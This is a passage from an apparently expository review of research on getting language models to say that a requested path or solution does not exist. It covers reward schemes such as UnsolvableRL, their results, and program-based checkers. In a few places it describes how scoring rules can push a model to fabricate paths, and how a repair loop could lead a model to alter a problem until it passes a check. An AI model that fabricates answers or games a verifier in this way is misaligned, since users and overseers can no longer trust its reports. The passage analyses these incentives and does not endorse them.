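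## Can models be made to report that no path exists?

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this rule a model that is unsure should always guess. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one may give some. The paper argues that models keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on such tests. It bases this argument on theory and the survey of benchmarks, not on a training experiment.

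"No path exists" is the correct answer when the requested path does not exist, so unlike "I don't know", it can earn full marks. But it is always wrong on a test like DeepRD, where every requested path exists, and a model trained only on such problems would never gain by writing it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has a chance c of being right, answering is worth

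c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. A target of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points, the figure in Yang and Wang's prompt about beams and disks, which had mixed effects.

### How UnsolvableRL scores answers

Peng and colleagues changed the rewards during training instead. Their method, UnsolvableRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. Each training problem goes through four steps:

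1. The model writes 12 answers.
2. A program scores each one.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. An update makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

The main scores are:

| Answer | Solvable problem | Infeasible problem |
|---|---|---|
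| Correct solution | +1 | – |
| Wrong solution | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |

Suppose three of the 12 answers to an infeasible maze are "unsolvable" and the other nine are routes through walls. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so step 3 gives +1.73 for each "unsolvable" and −0.58 for each route. If all 12 answers are routes, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the maze. The reward therefore has an effect only if the model already answers "unsolvable" occasionally.

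The answer "Beyond my capabilities" has a separate reward of λ(τ − β), where β is the share of the model's attempts that are correct, τ is a target for that share and λ is a constant. The target rises from 0.4 to 1 over 400 training steps because Peng and colleagues expected a model to stop admitting inability altogether once it had passed a fixed target. But with the target fixed at 0.4, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B still gave this answer to 4.4% of the problems, compared with 6.9% when the target rose.

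### When "unsolvable" is the better bet

Leaving that third reward aside, let p be the model's belief that a problem is infeasible, and q its chance of solving the problem if it is feasible. The expected scores are:

Declaring: p − 0.5(1 − p)

Attempting: (1 − p)q

Declaring is better when p − 0.5(1 − p) > (1 − p)q, which rearranges to

p > (0.5 + q)/(1.5 + q).

Without the penalty, the threshold is q/(1 + q). The penalty makes the most difference to weak models:

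| Chance of solving a feasible problem (q) | Threshold without penalty | Threshold with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

If false claims of unsolvability aren't penalised, a model that can't solve any problems loses nothing by always answering "unsolvable". Peng and colleagues use the case q = 0.1 to argue that a weak model would then end up rejecting every problem.

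The penalty can also make the reward favour giving a path when the model estimates that the path probably doesn't exist, because a false "unsolvable" loses half a point and a fabricated path loses nothing. If q = 0.8 and p = 0.55, attempting is worth 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, and declaring is worth 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.325. Deducting half a point for wrong solutions too would bring the threshold back to q/(1 + q), or 0.44. Peng and colleagues chose not to penalise wrong solutions so that the model would keep attempting hard problems.

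They also tried larger penalties on Qwen3-4B, in short runs of 40 training steps. As the penalty increased from 0.5 to 1 and then 2, the detection rate fell from 75.8% to 72.0% and then 69.4%, while solvable accuracy rose from 47.0% to 47.4% and then 47.9%. Both changes are in the direction the formula predicts.

### Results after training

The full training run took 320 steps on 348 solvable and 289 infeasible problems of the same types as those in the UnsolvableQA test set. Qwen3-4B's overall detection rate rose from 38.8% to 87.5% and its solvable accuracy from 43.4% to 69.4%. On the graph problems, the results in per cent were:

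| Group | Solvable accuracy, before → after | Detection rate, before → after | Sum of the two, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian path | 37.0 → 55.0 | 56.5 → 96.5 | 93.5 → 151.5 |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 37.5 → 41.1 | 57.0 → 94.5 | 94.5 → 135.6 |
| Easy mazes | 32.7 → 96.5 | 55.6 → 98.9 | 88.3 → 195.4 |
| Hard mazes | 13.3 → 65.8 | 64.5 → 89.0 | 77.8 → 154.8 |

Answering "unsolvable" at random can't produce a sum above 100. None of the four groups had a sum above 100 before training, and all of them did afterwards. Training therefore did more than make the models say "unsolvable" more often, even though Peng and colleagues don't report the rate of false claims.

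Smaller or weaker models gained less. Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate on infeasible Hamiltonian paths rose from 33% to 85%, but it still solved no mazes, so its detection rates of 95.2% on easy mazes and 79% on hard ones are weak evidence that it recognises impossible mazes. Llama3-8B-Distill's detection rate on infeasible Hamiltonian paths rose from 0% to 92%. It already answered "unsolvable" to about half of the impossible mazes before training, and it may have carried that answer over. On hard mazes, however, its detection rate fell from 52% to 35%.

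### Training without infeasible problems

Peng and colleagues also trained models for 120 steps with parts of the method left out. Each cell gives the overall accuracy on solvable problems, then the detection rate, both in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 38.8 | 23.0 / 41.7 | 15.9 / 34.6 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7 / 62.6 | 22.2 / 68.8 | 39.6 / 4.1 |
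| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2 / 44.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 | – |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6 / 84.8 | 21.6 / 85.0 | – |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6 / 81.5 | 24.2 / 74.2 | 40.1 / 46.3 |

Training Llama3-8B-Distill only on solvable problems more than doubled its accuracy on solvable problems but almost eliminated its ability to report infeasible ones. Adding infeasible problems and the penalty kept the gain in accuracy and raised detection of infeasible problems to 46.3%.

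In the two Qwen models, however, training on solvable problems alone raised detection rates by more than 20 percentage points. On easy mazes, Qwen3-4B reached a solvable accuracy of 88.5% and a detection rate of 76.6%, which is clear evidence that it recognised when no path existed. Peng and colleagues' conclusion that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without examples of them is therefore too strong. Getting better at searching mazes may be enough to make a model better at noticing that a search has failed.

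The penalty hurt detection most when the training data had no infeasible problems. After training on only solvable problems, Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate was 68.8% without the penalty and 4.2% with it. On mazes, which this model almost never solves, detection fell to zero. The scoring rules may explain this. If half of the 12 answers to a solvable maze are wrong routes and half are false claims that it is unsolvable, the wrong routes score 0 and the false claims score −0.5. The average is −0.25, so the wrong routes count as above average and training makes them more likely. Because the data has no infeasible mazes, the model is never rewarded for answering "unsolvable".

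When the data included both solvable and infeasible problems, the penalty had a smaller effect. It raised solvable accuracy by two or three points and lowered detection by about three points for Qwen3-4B and eleven for Qwen3-1.7B. Without the penalty, the average of the two rates was slightly higher for both models, and neither came close to rejecting everything, at least within 120 steps. Including infeasible problems evidently mattered more than the penalty.

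Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) came to a similar conclusion about mathematics problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. On their own test of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 2% of the time after ordinary training and 90% after the modified training. Its accuracy on a set of 40 competition problems was 57% after ordinary training and 50% after the modified training. A smaller mathematics model hardly learned to refuse.

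Most of Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems have missing or vague information, so the right response is "the question lacks information", not "no solution exists". A language model wrote the unanswerable versions in their training data, and about 13% of a hand-checked sample were faulty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which also studies "I don't know" answers in mathematics, reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

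### Unfamiliar puzzles and plain reachability

Peng and colleagues tested the trained models on two kinds of puzzle that weren't in the training data: the sliding-tile 8-puzzle and Zebra Logic, in which a solver works out who has what from a list of clues.

| Model and puzzle | Solvable accuracy, before → after | Detection rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 8-puzzle | 21.6% → 26.4% | 0% → 15.8% |
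| Qwen3-4B, Zebra Logic | 2.0% → 8.8% | 69.0% → 87.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8-puzzle | 0.8% → 1.2% | 0% → 1.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Zebra Logic | 9.0% → 5.3% | 36.0% → 47.3% |

Little of what the models learned about mazes and Hamiltonian paths seems to have carried over to the 8-puzzle or Zebra Logic. On the 8-puzzle, which is also a path-finding problem, Qwen3-4B still missed about five out of six unreachable targets. It detected 87% of the unsolvable Zebra Logic puzzles but solved only 8.8% of the solvable ones, so it could have reached that detection rate by answering "unsolvable" most of the time.

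The main results come from a single training run for each model, and the largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The prompt also included instructions for reporting an unsolvable problem, so the results don't show whether the models would do so without those instructions. Nearly half of the training and test problems were unsolvable. If such problems are much rarer in practice, a model trained on this mix may answer "unsolvable" too often.

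UnsolvableRL wasn't trained on plain reachability either. *Less is More* (2025) does train a model on this task, by having it imitate complete written searches. A program generates each search, listing the queue after every step. One example ends with an empty queue, the sentence "No unvisited nodes remain" and the answer "No". Unlike Zhong and colleagues' training sequences, this format can express that no path exists, and the answer comes only after the search has finished. But the test scores only the final answer, not whether the search was complete.

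### Checking the answer outside the model

Elaborate prompts and self-review have done little to make models recognise infeasible planning problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning problems, ten of them unsolvable. The tests covered six prompting strategies and three kinds of agent, in which the model acts step by step through tools. The models could declare a goal unachievable, but did so in fewer than 10% of attempts at the unsolvable problems, and almost never on solvable ones. The more elaborate prompting strategies used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain. Adding a critic to the agent didn't help either. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so the strongest systems of 2026 may do better.

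A program can check the answer more reliably. For plain reachability, there are three options:

| Check | What it guarantees | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Look up every edge of a proposed path | An accepted path exists | Whether another path exists if this one fails |
| Require a closed set for "no path" | An accepted "no path" is true | Whether a path exists if the set is invalid |
| Run a correct search program | The answer is right either way | Whether the program is correct |

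Checking each edge of a proposed path against the graph stops every fabricated path, but it can't establish that no path exists. Suppose a system sends each rejected path back to the model for another attempt. If no path exists, it will retry until it runs out of attempts, and the result will only support reporting that it didn't find one.

A search program finds the answer itself, and current models are good at writing one. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, compared models with and without code on a task that asks how many nodes lie within k steps of a given node. The graphs had 121 to 160 nodes and two-way edges. The table shows the share of problems that each model got right in at least one of several attempts:

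| Model | Reasoning in text | Writing and running code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.7% | 100% |

*Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) reports a similar result for finding the length of the shortest path. This task doesn't include requests for paths that don't exist, but finding the length reliably, like proving that no path exists, requires a complete search. When the model wrote a breadth-first search for a computer to run, the error was zero at all six path lengths tested. When the model carried out the search itself, calling a tool to look up nodes at each step, it became error-prone on longer paths. Giving a model access to the graph is therefore not enough if the model still has to keep track of the search.

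The three checks work best together:

1. A program reads the edges from the original request and runs a breadth-first search.
2. If the search reaches the target, a separate checker looks up every edge of the path.
3. If it doesn't, the checker confirms that the visited nodes form a closed set.
4. If the check fails, the system reports that it has no verified answer.

The checker protects against mistakes in the search program and needs only a few lines of code, since it doesn't search for anything. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* notes that checkers for satisfiability proofs can be small enough for someone to prove them correct, and the same applies to this checker.

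### When the program gets the wrong graph

All these guarantees apply only to the graph that the program receives, so a sound program can certify a false answer if the model copies the graph incorrectly. Suppose a model copies the six-node example into code and writes C→D instead of D→C. The search will return A→B→C→D→E→F, and a checker that uses the same copy will accept every edge. A model can just as easily leave out C→D when the graph does contain it. The search will then stop at {A, B, C}, and the checker will accept this as a closed set.

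Errors of this kind are common when models translate planning problems into a formal language for a planning program to solve. *Planetarium* (2024) found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations looked valid but only 24.8% were correct. GPT-4o is now old, but newer models still make these errors. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) put translations through automatic checks and a review by a language model, and translations that passed could still misstate the starting situation or the goal. Most of the tests used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, but translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern, often passing the checks but matching the reference problem less consistently.

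Rosa and colleagues' system also accepts a translation only if the planning program finds a plan. This makes sense if every problem has a solution, but the system would reject a faithful translation of an infeasible problem and send it back to the model for repair. The model could then pass only by changing the problem until it had a solution, much as fabricating a path changes the graph. A system that has to handle infeasible requests should accept either a plan or a proof that none exists.

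The safest way to avoid copying errors is to have a program extract the graph instead of having the model copy it. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that does this with regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches against text. For an edge list, one pattern can pick out every pair of nodes joined by an arrow. A faulty pattern could still drop or reverse edges, but developers can test a pattern once and reuse it for every request in the same format.

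Patterns work less well when connections are described in ordinary prose, as in Tran and Saparov's long texts about citations. A model may have to extract the edges from such texts, and someone then has to compare them with the text. A proposed path can be checked by finding the passage that supports each step. Checking a proposed closed set requires reading the whole text for edges that lead out of the set, because any edges the model missed won't be in the extracted list.
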